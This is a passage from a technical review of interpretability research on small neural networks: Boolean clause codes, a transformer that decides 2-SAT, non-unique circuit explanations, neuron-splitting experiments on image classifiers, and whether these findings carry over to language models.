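The allowance in step 2 presumably makes room for the two other True variables in each input, which can have negative weights and lower the output. Adler and colleagues repeated the test on 50 trained networks with 2,000 inputs each:

| | False positives | False negatives | Exact set of matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.7% | 1.7% | – |
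| Codes alone | 6.8% | 7.7% | 82.6% |

The codes alone give the right yes-or-no answer on about 93 per cent of inputs. They also show where the matches are, which the network's single output cannot do. Since half the inputs are True, the figures imply that the decoder finds exactly the right positions on about 72 per cent of True inputs, a wrong or incomplete set on 20 per cent, and nothing on 8 per cent. Many of the incomplete answers are nearly right. The decoder makes seven mistakes on a sample of 40 inputs that Adler and colleagues print in full. In three, it misses one of several overlapping matches, and in another it is off by one position.

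This is better evidence for the codes than a trained readout would be, because the U-AND experiments on untrained layers showed that a trained readout with enough adjustable parameters can recover ANDs even from random neurons. Here the codes come directly from the signs of the weights, and the decoder has only one adjustable number, the 1.9.

The missing negative witnesses seem to matter, since the false-positive rate without them is almost ten times that of the full network. Their weights alternate between positive and negative, so they detect near-misses much as the negative witnesses for two-variable clauses do.

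The missing negative witnesses can't explain the extra false negatives, because removing evidence for False should only make a True answer more likely. The decoder's strict rule is a better candidate, since a single weak neuron makes it miss the whole code. If a code has 13 neurons and each independently falls short 0.6 per cent of the time, the decoder misses the code 7.5 per cent of the time. The network's output neuron adds up its inputs, so one weak neuron has little effect on the network's answer.

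The decoder also ignores positive witnesses outside the code, although the code neurons supply only about 64 per cent of the contributions by Adler and colleagues' measure. The test therefore changes three things at once, and no version of it adds the negative witnesses back. A cleaner experiment would set only the negative witnesses' output weights to zero, keep the other trained output weights and readjust the output threshold. If the false-positive rate stayed near 7 per cent, the negative witnesses would account for most of the gap.

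### A transformer that decides satisfiability

The most complete set of checks comes from work on a network that performs the other Boolean task, deciding whether a given formula is satisfiable. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained the network on 2-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause is an OR of two literals. Unlike 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, 2-SAT can be solved in polynomial time.

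The researchers generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables. They labelled the formulas with a conventional solver and trained the network on 60 per cent of them. The network received each formula as a row of symbols, such as (x₀ x₁)(x₁ ¬x₂) for two clauses, followed by a colon. At the colon it had to predict "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

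The network was a small *transformer*, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every symbol in its input. In each layer, *attention* copies information between positions, and then a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), an ordinary hidden layer of neurons, processes each position separately. This transformer had two layers, with 512 ReLU neurons in each MLP, and reached 99.76 per cent accuracy on test formulas.

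The first layer works as a parser. At the second literal of each clause, attention goes mainly to that literal and the one before it, so the vector at this position represents the whole clause. Besides looking at typical examples, Palumbo and colleagues calculated the least attention the clause could receive in any possible formula, and most of it still stayed within the clause. The only exception was the first clause, where the rest of the attention went to the opening parenthesis, which carries no useful information.

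To identify which clause a vector represents, the researchers computed a reference vector for every possible clause and chose the closest match. This recovered every clause in 80,000 test formulas when the order of the two literals in a clause was ignored. When the order also had to be right, the list of clauses was wrong for about 85 per cent of formulas. An OR has the same value in either order, so discarding the order doesn't affect the network's answer.

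### Trying all the assignments

The second layer was harder to explain because its attention patterns didn't reveal an algorithm, so Palumbo and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. The scores for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" were almost exact negatives of each other, which left only one number to explain. Everything after the MLP's ReLU is linear, so each neuron has a single effective output weight for this number, as in a clause network with one output.

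Only 34 of the 512 neurons had a noticeable effect, and all 34 had positive output weights, which makes them positive witnesses in the terms of the clause networks. Information that bypassed the MLP always lowered the score by a fairly constant amount of less than six units, and so acted as the threshold that the neurons' output had to exceed.

The researchers then grouped the satisfiable formulas by which assignments satisfied them, and measured each neuron's average output for each group. One neuron responded most to formulas that are True when x₀ is True and the other four variables are False. Each of the 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments had at least one neuron that responded to it. The network apparently checks the formula against all 32 assignments and outputs "satisfiable" if any of them works.

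A single neuron can check an assignment by detecting clauses that the assignment breaks. For example, the assignment in which all five variables are True breaks a clause only if both literals are negated, which is the case for a quarter of all possible clauses. Palumbo and colleagues show that the neuron needs only a positive bias, a large negative weight on each of these clauses and no weight on the others. It is then active only if the formula contains none of the clauses that the assignment breaks.

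Many of the trained neurons respond to several assignments, and satisfying an extra assignment sometimes makes a neuron less active. The researchers therefore described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists one to three assignments for each neuron, which is active if the formula is True under any of them. The more flexible description uses a small decision tree for each neuron, which can include conditions such as "True under this assignment but not under that one".

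### Four tests with measured errors

Palumbo and colleagues propose four requirements, which they call axioms, for judging whether an explanation describes the network step by step. The explanation must have the same number of steps as the network, here three: listing the clauses, checking assignments, and combining the results with OR. It also needs two sets of translation rules. One converts the network's activity into the explanation's terms, such as a list of clauses, and the other converts those terms back into activity. In plain words, the axioms are:

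1. *Prefix equivalence.* Run the explanation from the start up to some step. Its result should match what the translation reads from the network at that point.
2. *Component equivalence.* Start from what the translation reads at one step of the network. The explanation should correctly predict the next step.
3. *Prefix replaceability.* Replace the network's first steps with the explanation, translate back and run the rest of the network. The final answer should stay the same.
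4. *Component replaceability.* Replace only one step of the network, with the same requirement.

The error for each axiom is the share of formulas on which it fails. These are the figures for the decision-tree description, given as upper limits of 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Axiom | Listing the clauses | Checking assignments | Combining with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
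| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

A formula counts as correct only if the description is right about all 34 neurons. If mistakes are independent, the 18.2 per cent error rate for formulas corresponds to an error rate of about 0.6 per cent per neuron.

Reading and replacing are separate tests, as the first step shows. The clauses can be read perfectly, but replacing the first layer with a clean list of clauses changes the final answer for up to 4.2 per cent of formulas. The replacement removes everything else the layer passes on, such as traces of earlier clauses and variation in the vector at the colon, and some of that evidently affects the answer.

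The good replacement results for the second step depend on assigning active neurons a high output. The researchers count a neuron as active if its output is above 0.5, but when translating the logical values back into outputs, they set active neurons to 2, which is enough for a single neuron to produce the answer "satisfiable". Setting them to 0.5 instead raises the error from 1.28 to about 25 per cent. In the real network, the outputs of several moderately active neurons may have to add up before the score is high enough. The OR therefore simplifies a weighted sum, and the test shows that this simplification works when active neurons have higher outputs than they often do.

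To show why the prefix axioms are necessary, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the explanation by replacing each clause with a random one 1 per cent of the time. Testing the later steps one at a time gave the same errors as before, because each test started from the network's own activity. The prefix tests detected the damage at every step, and their error for the final answer rose from 1.28 to 3.15 per cent.

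### When the right answer proves little

The simpler description of the 34 neurons has a higher error than the decision trees for the neurons themselves (30.9 per cent compared with 18.2 per cent), but a lower error for the final answer (0.29 per cent compared with 1.28 per cent).

The published list of neurons explains this odd result. In the simpler description, the 34 neurons cover all 32 assignments, and each is active only when the formula is satisfiable. The description therefore solves every formula of this size correctly, and it disagrees with the network only on the roughly 0.24 per cent of test formulas that the network gets wrong. Any other correct method for 2-SAT would agree with the network just as often, even if it worked differently.

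The decision trees, by contrast, introduce errors. Suppose a formula is True under exactly two assignments, one with x₀, x₂ and x₃ True and one with only x₂ True. The tree for each assignment's neuron requires that the other assignment not satisfy the formula. The trees therefore predict that no neuron is active, so they wrongly classify the formula as unsatisfiable.

The simpler description is better for predicting the answer, but the decision trees are better for understanding what the neurons do. Only comparing internal states can show this advantage of the decision trees, which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by its final answers alone.

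### What happens with more variables

Brute force is a reasonable solution for five variables, because a random formula of this size has only 32 assignments and about two of them satisfy it on average. The number of assignments doubles with each additional variable, reaching 512 at nine variables, as many as the MLP has neurons, and more than a million at 20. With more than nine variables, a network of the same size could not give each assignment its own neuron, so networks trained on larger formulas may not use this method.

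A much faster method exists for 2-SAT. The clause x₁ ∨ x₂ means that if either variable is False, the other must be True. The method follows chains of such implications through the formula, which is unsatisfiable exactly when setting some variable to True forces it to be False, and setting it to False forces it to be True. Repeating the analysis with eight, ten and twelve variables would show whether training starts to produce networks that use something like this method, produces networks whose neurons share assignments, or starts to fail.

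*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2019) describes NeuroSAT, an earlier network for SAT. NeuroSAT has one vector for each literal and one for each clause, and repeatedly passes information between literals and the clauses that contain them. It uses the same weights for every literal, so it accepts formulas of any size, and running it for more rounds let it solve larger problems than those it had trained on. However, its designers built in the separation of literals from clauses, whereas the 2-SAT transformer received a flat row of symbols and formed its clause vectors during training.

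Another approach is to train a transformer to write out the steps of a SAT solver, including its guesses, deductions and backtracking, as Pan, Ganesh and colleagues did in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024). They also proved that a transformer can in principle solve 3-SAT this way. Their trained models performed well on new kinds of formulas at the sizes used in training, but generalised poorly to longer ones. Training a network on the steps of a general method therefore doesn't guarantee that it learns to apply the method to longer formulas.

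### Many explanations for one network

The two descriptions of the 2-SAT neurons illustrate a wider problem, which is that the usual tests may not pick out a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes the XOR of two variables with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

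The first of two searches started from the network and looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answer when everything else is removed. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they listed the ways to describe its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activity, and found an average of 536 per circuit and 45,543 in total.

The second search started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match between steps and neurons, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activity of the matched neurons from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

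A small invented network shows how this can happen. It has four neurons, and its output neuron answers True if their total is above ½:

| Neurons kept | Neither True | Only x₁ True | Only x₂ True | Both True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first pair of neurons works like the negative witnesses of a two-variable clause. The second pair counts the True variables and subtracts the case where both are True. Each pair computes XOR without the other, so both are perfect circuits, as is the whole network. Three of the four three-neuron selections also compute XOR, so six of the 16 possible selections are perfect circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two explanations, because the two pairs are the same size. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that they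 could not use simplicity to narrow the explanations of their networks to one.

Their totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, they list all 24 descriptions of one circuit. Two of these differ only in whether one neuron computes the OR of its two inputs or copies the first. The first input is "not both True" and the second is "neither True". Whenever the second holds, so does the first, so OR and copying give the same result on every input the network can receive. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that have no effect.

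Even a strict count would leave several explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

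In *Transformers are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues studied bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets with a limit on nesting depth. They proved that very different transformers can solve this task, including some in which a layer's attention pattern is almost random. Ordinary training also produced a wide range of attention patterns. An attention pattern that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence on its own. Palumbo and colleagues started from attention patterns when they described the first layer as a parser, but their reading and replacement tests separately support that description.

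### Checks that narrow the choice

Some checks rule out many more explanations than others. In the invented XOR network, a test that checks only whether the answer is True or False accepts all six perfect circuits, including the full network. Comparing the size of the output rules out the other five. The full network produces a total of 2 when exactly one variable is True, whichever variable it is, and none of the other five does so in both cases.

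Another check is to remove the proposed mechanism and leave the rest of the network in place. The network can still compute XOR without the first pair of neurons because the second pair takes over, so the first pair is not the whole explanation. Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar standard from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. An explanation of the consecutive-four network that included the codes but omitted the negative witnesses would not meet this standard.

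Comparing internal states also helps, as the 2-SAT network showed, but only if the translation rules are simple. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that computes 1/x at a step where the explanation uses x. The explanation passes all four tests if the translation can be any function, because the translation can then do the division itself, but the explanation fails the first test if the translation must be linear. For clause networks, a fixed rule such as "four positive weights on a positive witness" restricts the translation even further, making this kind of error less likely.

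The number of explanations also depends on the task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, then did not change significantly as more gates were added. They had expected a network that computes more gates to use a smaller part of itself for each one. A clause network with many clauses and few neurons may have fewer explanations for the same reason, though its single output gives the researcher fewer answers to check than a network with a separate output for each gate.

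## Testing whether a result carries over to real networks

In a clause experiment, the researcher decides what the features are, how often they occur and how the network receives them. Researchers have almost none of this control with networks trained on images or text, so a result that holds for clauses can fail in those networks for several unrelated reasons.

### What the Boolean setting assumes

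Each assumption supports a different conclusion:

| Assumption | Conclusion that rests on it | How real networks may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher knows the features | A sign pattern can be matched with a clause, and a split can keep the right inputs together | Nobody has a list of the true features |
| Features are independent | Overlap between codes comes from the network, not the data | Some features usually occur together, and others never do |
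| Features matter equally | An average number of codes per clause describes the network | A few features are very common and most are rare |
| Features are True or False | One threshold turns a neuron into an AND | Features vary in strength, and some may need several dimensions |
| Inputs arrive separately | Each column of input weights belongs to one variable | Each input number mixes many features |
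| There is one hidden layer | The sign of the output weight separates positive from negative witnesses | Later layers can reverse a neuron's effect |
| There are one or two outputs | The errors of all clauses add up in one sum | A language model has tens of thousands of outputs |

Adler and colleagues had already relaxed some of these assumptions slightly, with shared variables, fixed embeddings and two outputs. If an assumption fails, only the conclusions that depend on it are lost. When the features are unknown, researchers can still measure whether splitting neurons raises accuracy, but not whether it separates the right features. In a network with thousands of outputs, errors do not all add to the same sum, so the limit of about one clause per neuron may not apply, but clause codes could still exist.

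The assumption that inputs are separate is probably the hardest to defend. Newgas points out that real models have to compute with features already in superposition, a difficulty his U-AND experiments deliberately removed. In the provable constructions, the required width also grows much faster when the inputs are in superposition.

Real features may not be binary either. Engels and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found that language models represent days, months and years as positions on a circle in two dimensions. Replacing the activity in these dimensions changed the models' answers on two tasks. Researchers disagree about whether such a circle is one feature or several correlated ones sharing the same two dimensions, but either way a single True-or-False value cannot describe it.

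### Adding a learned embedding

Fixed Parameter Expansion (FPE) splits trained neurons without adding non-zero weights. It is a good test case because Kong and colleagues applied it to increasingly realistic tasks. With fixed Boolean inputs, splitting neurons by clause consistently beat splitting them at random.

Their first change was to put a trainable linear layer E in front of the network, so that the hidden layer receives Ex instead of the assignment x. Each of its inputs can now mix several variables, so the researchers could no longer simply keep the four variables of a clause together. They grouped the inputs by clustering the Gram matrix instead. With eight clauses, the accuracies were:

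| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Feature-based split | Random split | Share of dense errors removed by the random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3% | 78.2% | 76.3% | 20% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 28% |
| 16 | 87.1% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 40% |
| 32 | 91.6% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 33% |

With eight or more neurons, the feature-based split has no clear advantage. At eight neurons the margins are wide (±2.8 points for both splits), but at 28 neurons they are only ±0.3, and the accuracies are 93.7 and 93.6 per cent.

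With fixed inputs, a random split can leave a neuron without some of the variables in a clause. A learned embedding can avoid this problem because each of its outputs can depend on any variable. For example, if one output is e = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, a neuron that receives only e can still compute the whole clause as ReLU(e − 3).

For the same reason, a split no longer guarantees that two clauses stay separate. The collision argument is based on the number of clauses whose variables all reach a neuron, and splitting doesn't affect this number in the same way when the embedding is learned. Accuracy still rises by 5.5 points at eight neurons. Either splitting reduces interference less directly than the collision argument implies, or the extra neurons help for some other reason.

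The tie could also mean that the clustering failed to find the clauses. One could check this by using the formula to assign each embedding output to the clause whose variables have the largest weights in that output. If this split also tied with the random one, the placement of the inputs would no longer matter.

The last column of the table shows a ceiling effect here too. The relative gain in accuracy is largest in the narrowest networks, but the share of errors removed is lowest at four neurons.

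Adding clauses didn't produce a clear trend either. With eight neurons, the random split gained between 4.3 and 7.4 points at every formula size from four clauses to 32, whereas with fixed inputs the gain grew at first and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues suggest that a trainable embedding makes the split network more robust as features are added. That may be right, but the link between the number of features and the benefit of splitting is still weaker here than with fixed inputs.

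### From clauses to images

The next task was to classify images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Kong and colleagues passed each image through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and fed CLIP's 512 output numbers to a classifier with one hidden layer. This task breaks several assumptions, because the features are unknown, the inputs are continuous mixtures and there are 100 outputs.

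| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Feature-based split | Random split | Share of the gap to 79.4% closed by the random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 40% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 38% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.7% | 72.8% | 32% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% | 23% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 25% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% | – |

The two splits again perform almost equally well, and the gain nearly vanishes at 128 neurons. Accuracy levels off just above 79 per cent, so wider networks of this kind probably couldn't correct most of the remaining errors. The last column therefore measures the gain against 79.4 per cent, the best result in the table. At 32 and 64 neurons, splitting still closes about a quarter of the gap to that figure, but this is less than one percentage point of accuracy. Splitting each neuron into four let a 32-neuron network match a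 dense network with only about 1.2 times as many weights.

Kong and colleagues think the two splits tied because the clustering probably failed to recover the true features. Another possible reason is that image data are redundant. Half of CLIP's 512 numbers may still carry most of the information about an object, so a neuron can work without the other half. The same applies to raw pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. On FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures used without CLIP, a network with three neurons improved from 63.5 per cent to 79.1 with the feature-based split and 79.8 with the random one. A read-once formula has no such redundancy, because no other variable can replace a missing one.

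Placement still matters a little on images. In one variant, the researchers repeatedly removed the connections with the smallest weights after the split and restored others at random. This improved on a single random split by 4.5 per cent with four original neurons, 1.9 per cent with eight and 0.5 per cent with 16.

The best evidence that splitting relieves a shortage of neurons comes from an experiment that varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes. These are the random split's gains in percentage points:

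| Neurons before splitting | 40 classes | 60 classes | 80 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The gain mostly grows with the number of classes and shrinks with the number of neurons. With ten neurons, the share of errors removed also rises, from about 4 per cent at 40 classes to 16 per cent at 100, so a ceiling effect can't explain the pattern. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the number of classes is only a proxy for the number of features. Each class also adds an output, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more features from the effect of more outputs.

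On ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The researchers again used CLIP inputs, but with a five-layer network of 6 to 16 neurons per hidden layer, and reported results only for the random split. With 16 neurons, accuracy rose from 46.9 to 47.0 per cent.

The larger number of classes should have increased the gain, so the extra layers are a likely reason for the small effect. In experiments on CIFAR-100 with two copies per neuron, splitting improved an eight-neuron network with one hidden layer by about 15 per cent in relative terms, but a five-layer network by only 2.6 per cent. The method also differs in deep networks, where the researchers split the neurons of every other layer to keep the connections from becoming too sparse. But the gain was larger in still deeper networks, at 11 per cent with seven layers and 8.7 per cent with nine,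 perhaps because very narrow deep networks are hard to train.

### When the baseline has learned nothing

CLIP's weights stayed fixed in these experiments. Kong and colleagues also trained a classifier together with its own image-processing network, a convolutional neural network (CNN), on the raw CIFAR-100 images. When the CNN passed 512 numbers to the classifier, the results were:

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Feature-based split | Random split |
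|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0% | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 42.3% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 13.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 50.9% | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 57.9% | 58.0% | 58.1% |

With 100 equally common classes, guessing is right 1 per cent of the time, so the dense networks with four and eight neurons had learned nothing. The reported spread of ±0.0 suggests that all ten runs failed. Having too few neurons can't fully explain this, because eight were enough for 57.8 per cent accuracy on CLIP inputs. In these two rows, splitting fixed a training failure, so the huge relative improvement doesn't measure interference. When the dense network trains properly, splitting adds less than two percentage points at 32 neurons and almost nothing at 64.

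The first two rows also contain the one clear exception to the ties between the splits, which dead neurons could explain. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient, so it can't recover on its own. The CNN's outputs are never negative, so a neuron with too much negative weight can get stuck this way. For example, if every input is 1, a neuron with weights 1, 1, −2 and −2 has a total of −2 and outputs zero. A copy that receives only the first two inputs outputs 2 and can learn again, but a copy with one positive and one negative weight has a total of −1 and stays dead.

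Clustering puts inputs with similar weights together, so a feature-based split should revive dead neurons more often than a random one. This explanation is a guess, but one could easily test it by counting the neurons that output zero on every training image just before and after the split.

### Masks with overlapping inputs

A gain in accuracy on images doesn't show that reduced interference caused it. Kong and colleagues tested their explanation with a second way of making neurons sparse. In FPE, the copies of a neuron receive *disjoint* inputs, meaning that no input goes to more than one copy. In the control, every copy receives the same number of inputs as before, but each one draws its inputs at random and independently. Some inputs therefore reach several copies and others reach none. On the CLIP version of CIFAR-100, the results were:

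| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Disjoint inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

With eight neurons, overlapping inputs gain 7.0 points, compared with 8.0 for disjoint inputs. With 32 neurons, overlapping inputs do worse than the dense network. Kong and colleagues conclude that widening alone does not explain the improvement, and that disjoint inputs help by reducing collisions between features.

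Their theory doesn't support the second part of this conclusion. With two copies per neuron, each copy receives a random half of the inputs under either scheme. Both schemes therefore give a copy the same chance of receiving all the inputs of two features, and they have the same expected number of collisions. In the appendix that derives the collision estimate, they state that the argument doesn't require disjoint inputs. Something else must explain the advantage of disjoint inputs at 32 neurons.

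One candidate explanation is the loss of trained weights. If the two copies of a neuron draw their inputs independently, the network resumes training with about a quarter of its learned input connections missing from both copies and another quarter present in both. A disjoint split keeps each connection exactly once, apart from the few that the method removes to keep the total constant. This damage matters little in a network that performs poorly, but in one that performs well it could outweigh the benefit of extra neurons. This fits the change from a gain to a loss between 16 and 32 neurons.

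One could test this explanation by imposing both kinds of sparsity before training, when there are no learned weights to lose. If disjoint inputs still did better, their advantage would have to come from the arrangement.

A further control rules out preventing overfitting as the reason random masking helps. DropConnect, a standard training method, draws a new random mask at every step and then uses all the weights, scaled down, at test time. It did worse than the dense network at every width, scoring 54.9 per cent at eight neurons compared with 57.8 per cent for the dense network.

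For images, the class experiment is the best support for Kong and colleagues' view that the benefits come mainly from reducing interference. On CIFAR-100, neurons in the split networks were also less similar to one another, but the zeros alone would produce this difference, as in the Boolean networks. Nobody can repeat the clause-by-clause checks on images, because the features are not known.

The researchers acknowledge that their feature-based splits on real data rely on heuristics, and that better ways of finding features might produce larger gains. They also note that the benefit shrinks once a dense network has enough capacity. Actual speedups would depend on hardware and software that handle sparse weights well, and the researchers haven't yet tried the method on networks the size of a modern transformer.

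### Superposition and the size of language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a toy model and evidence from language models to examine whether superposition could explain why larger models make better predictions. The toy model stores features of different frequencies in m dimensions, and varying the strength of weight decay changes how much they overlap. When the model stored only the most common features, its loss depended on the frequency of the features it left out. When it stored all the features in overlapping directions, its loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

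The researchers compared this prediction with four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined the model's *head*, the final matrix, which has one row of weights per token. The average squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted 1/m.

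The overlap result is less informative than it looks. Randomly chosen directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and for n directions of equal length the average can't be lower than

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.00098, compared with 0.001 for random directions, so almost any arrangement that spreads the tokens evenly would pass the test.

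The fit to the loss is stronger evidence, but it has other possible explanations. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model how processing in these layers contributes to the loss. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers. The results make it very plausible that language models store more tokens than they have dimensions, but they don't show that the hidden layers compute ANDs with shared neurons.

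The study bears more directly on the assumption that all features matter equally. In text, token frequencies roughly follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so the thousandth most common token is about a thousand times rarer than the most common one. According to the toy model, such differences in frequency strongly affect the loss when superposition is weak and hardly affect it when superposition is strong. An experiment with equally common clauses might therefore be a good guide to networks with strong superposition but a poor guide to those with weak superposition.

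### Connections created by interference

Sharing neurons also makes weights harder to read. When two neighbouring layers both store features in superposition, a useful connection from one feature to another also connects other features that share the same neurons. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unintended connections *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

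Their first model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and has to reproduce them. Ideally, each output would depend only on its own input, so any other connections count as interference. When the researchers trained two such models from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study (2023), had found similar patterns in a one-layer language model. The resemblance is only qualitative, but it suggests that real models have interference weights too.

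A second model, which had to combine features, stored 128 of them in 16 dimensions. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding all small weights would remove some useful ones and keep some interference.

This is a serious problem when looking for clause codes in a language model. Four positive weights from the features of a supposed clause might form a code, or they might be side effects of other connections. Comparing the total number of patterns with the number in a random matrix corrects for chance on average, but can't show which individual patterns are real. A better check is to remove one connection at a time and measure the effect on the loss. Ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections, far too many to test, but Olah and colleagues expect the test to be feasible for a small number of weights, which would be enough to examine a few clauses.

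Olah and colleagues also trained a model with two groups of 100 features that never occur together. The weights between the groups varied much more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative, probably because such weights do no harm. When a feature in one group is active, every feature in the other should be zero, and a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. In a read-once formula, any two clauses can hold at the same time, so a strong negative connection between them could cause errors. Correlated features may therefore produce quite different codes from those in the clause experiments.

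### The search for clause-like codes

No published study seems to have tested directly whether language models use clause codes. In the closest experiment, which Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that recognise two-token compound words, a natural case of AND. Single neurons in early layers could distinguish a compound from pairs that shared only one of its tokens, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from all the other combinations in the data.

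This closely resembles a clause code, including the near-miss inputs. But the experiment measured activity, so it doesn't show whether the two tokens have matching weight signs on these neurons. The study also suggests caution about scale, because switching off a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

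More recent work supports the idea that small groups of neurons are useful units in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. On questions that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented each step, and changing their activity changed the answer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers the hypothesis, not yet established, that when a neuron responds to several concepts, a small set of neurons active at the same time identifies which concept is present, as a code is supposed to do.

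In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) studied sign patterns in four language models. They examined the *residual stream*, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they took 50 example tokens and looked for dimensions that had the same sign for most of them. These patterns distinguished a concept's tokens from others almost perfectly when the model read each token on its own, and somewhat less well in running text.

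Reversing the signs also made the model less likely to produce the concept, whereas reversing randomly chosen dimensions had no effect. But the effect appeared only after the researchers had reversed about 200 to 500 dimensions, and a clause code usually consists of a handful of neurons. The signs also belong to the model's activity rather than its weights, and a category such as animals is not an AND of two known features. The study shows that signs can carry a lot of information in a language model, but it leaves open whether such models use clause codes.

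Compound words would suit a direct test. A researcher could trace the effective weight from each of the two tokens to every neuron in an early layer and count the neurons on which both weights are positive. For the first token, this calculation would have to include attention, which copies information from one position to the next. The count could then be compared with that for equally common pairs of tokens that don't form a compound but have the same balance of positive and negative weights. Reversing the sign of one of the two weights on the neurons where both are positive should harm recognition of that compound more than recognition of others.

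### A procedure for testing transfer

The FPE experiments suggest a more orderly way to move from clauses to real networks:

1. *Relax one assumption at a time.* The step from Boolean inputs to CLIP changed at least three, so a tie between the two splits could have several causes. Real data should come last, after separate tests of correlated features, mixed inputs, extra outputs and extra layers.
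2. *Fix the prediction beforehand, along with the measure.* The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as the learned embedding showed. The collision argument also predicts that overlapping and disjoint inputs work equally well. If the researchers had written this down first, the gap at 32 neurons would have counted against the argument.
3. *Include a control that removes the proposed cause.* Bhagat and colleagues did this when they set the mixing term in their toy model to zero and the supposed benefit of superposition disappeared. The control should leave everything else as it was, including the number of neurons and weights.
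4. *Continue until the effect stops, and report where that happens.* A baseline that has learned nothing doesn't count as evidence in either direction.

A simple first step for FPE would be to make the clause frequencies unequal. In the formula with eight clauses and eight neurons, one could choose the clause for each True example so that the second clause is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. The most common clause would then account for 37 per cent of the True examples, and the four rarest together for 23 per cent.

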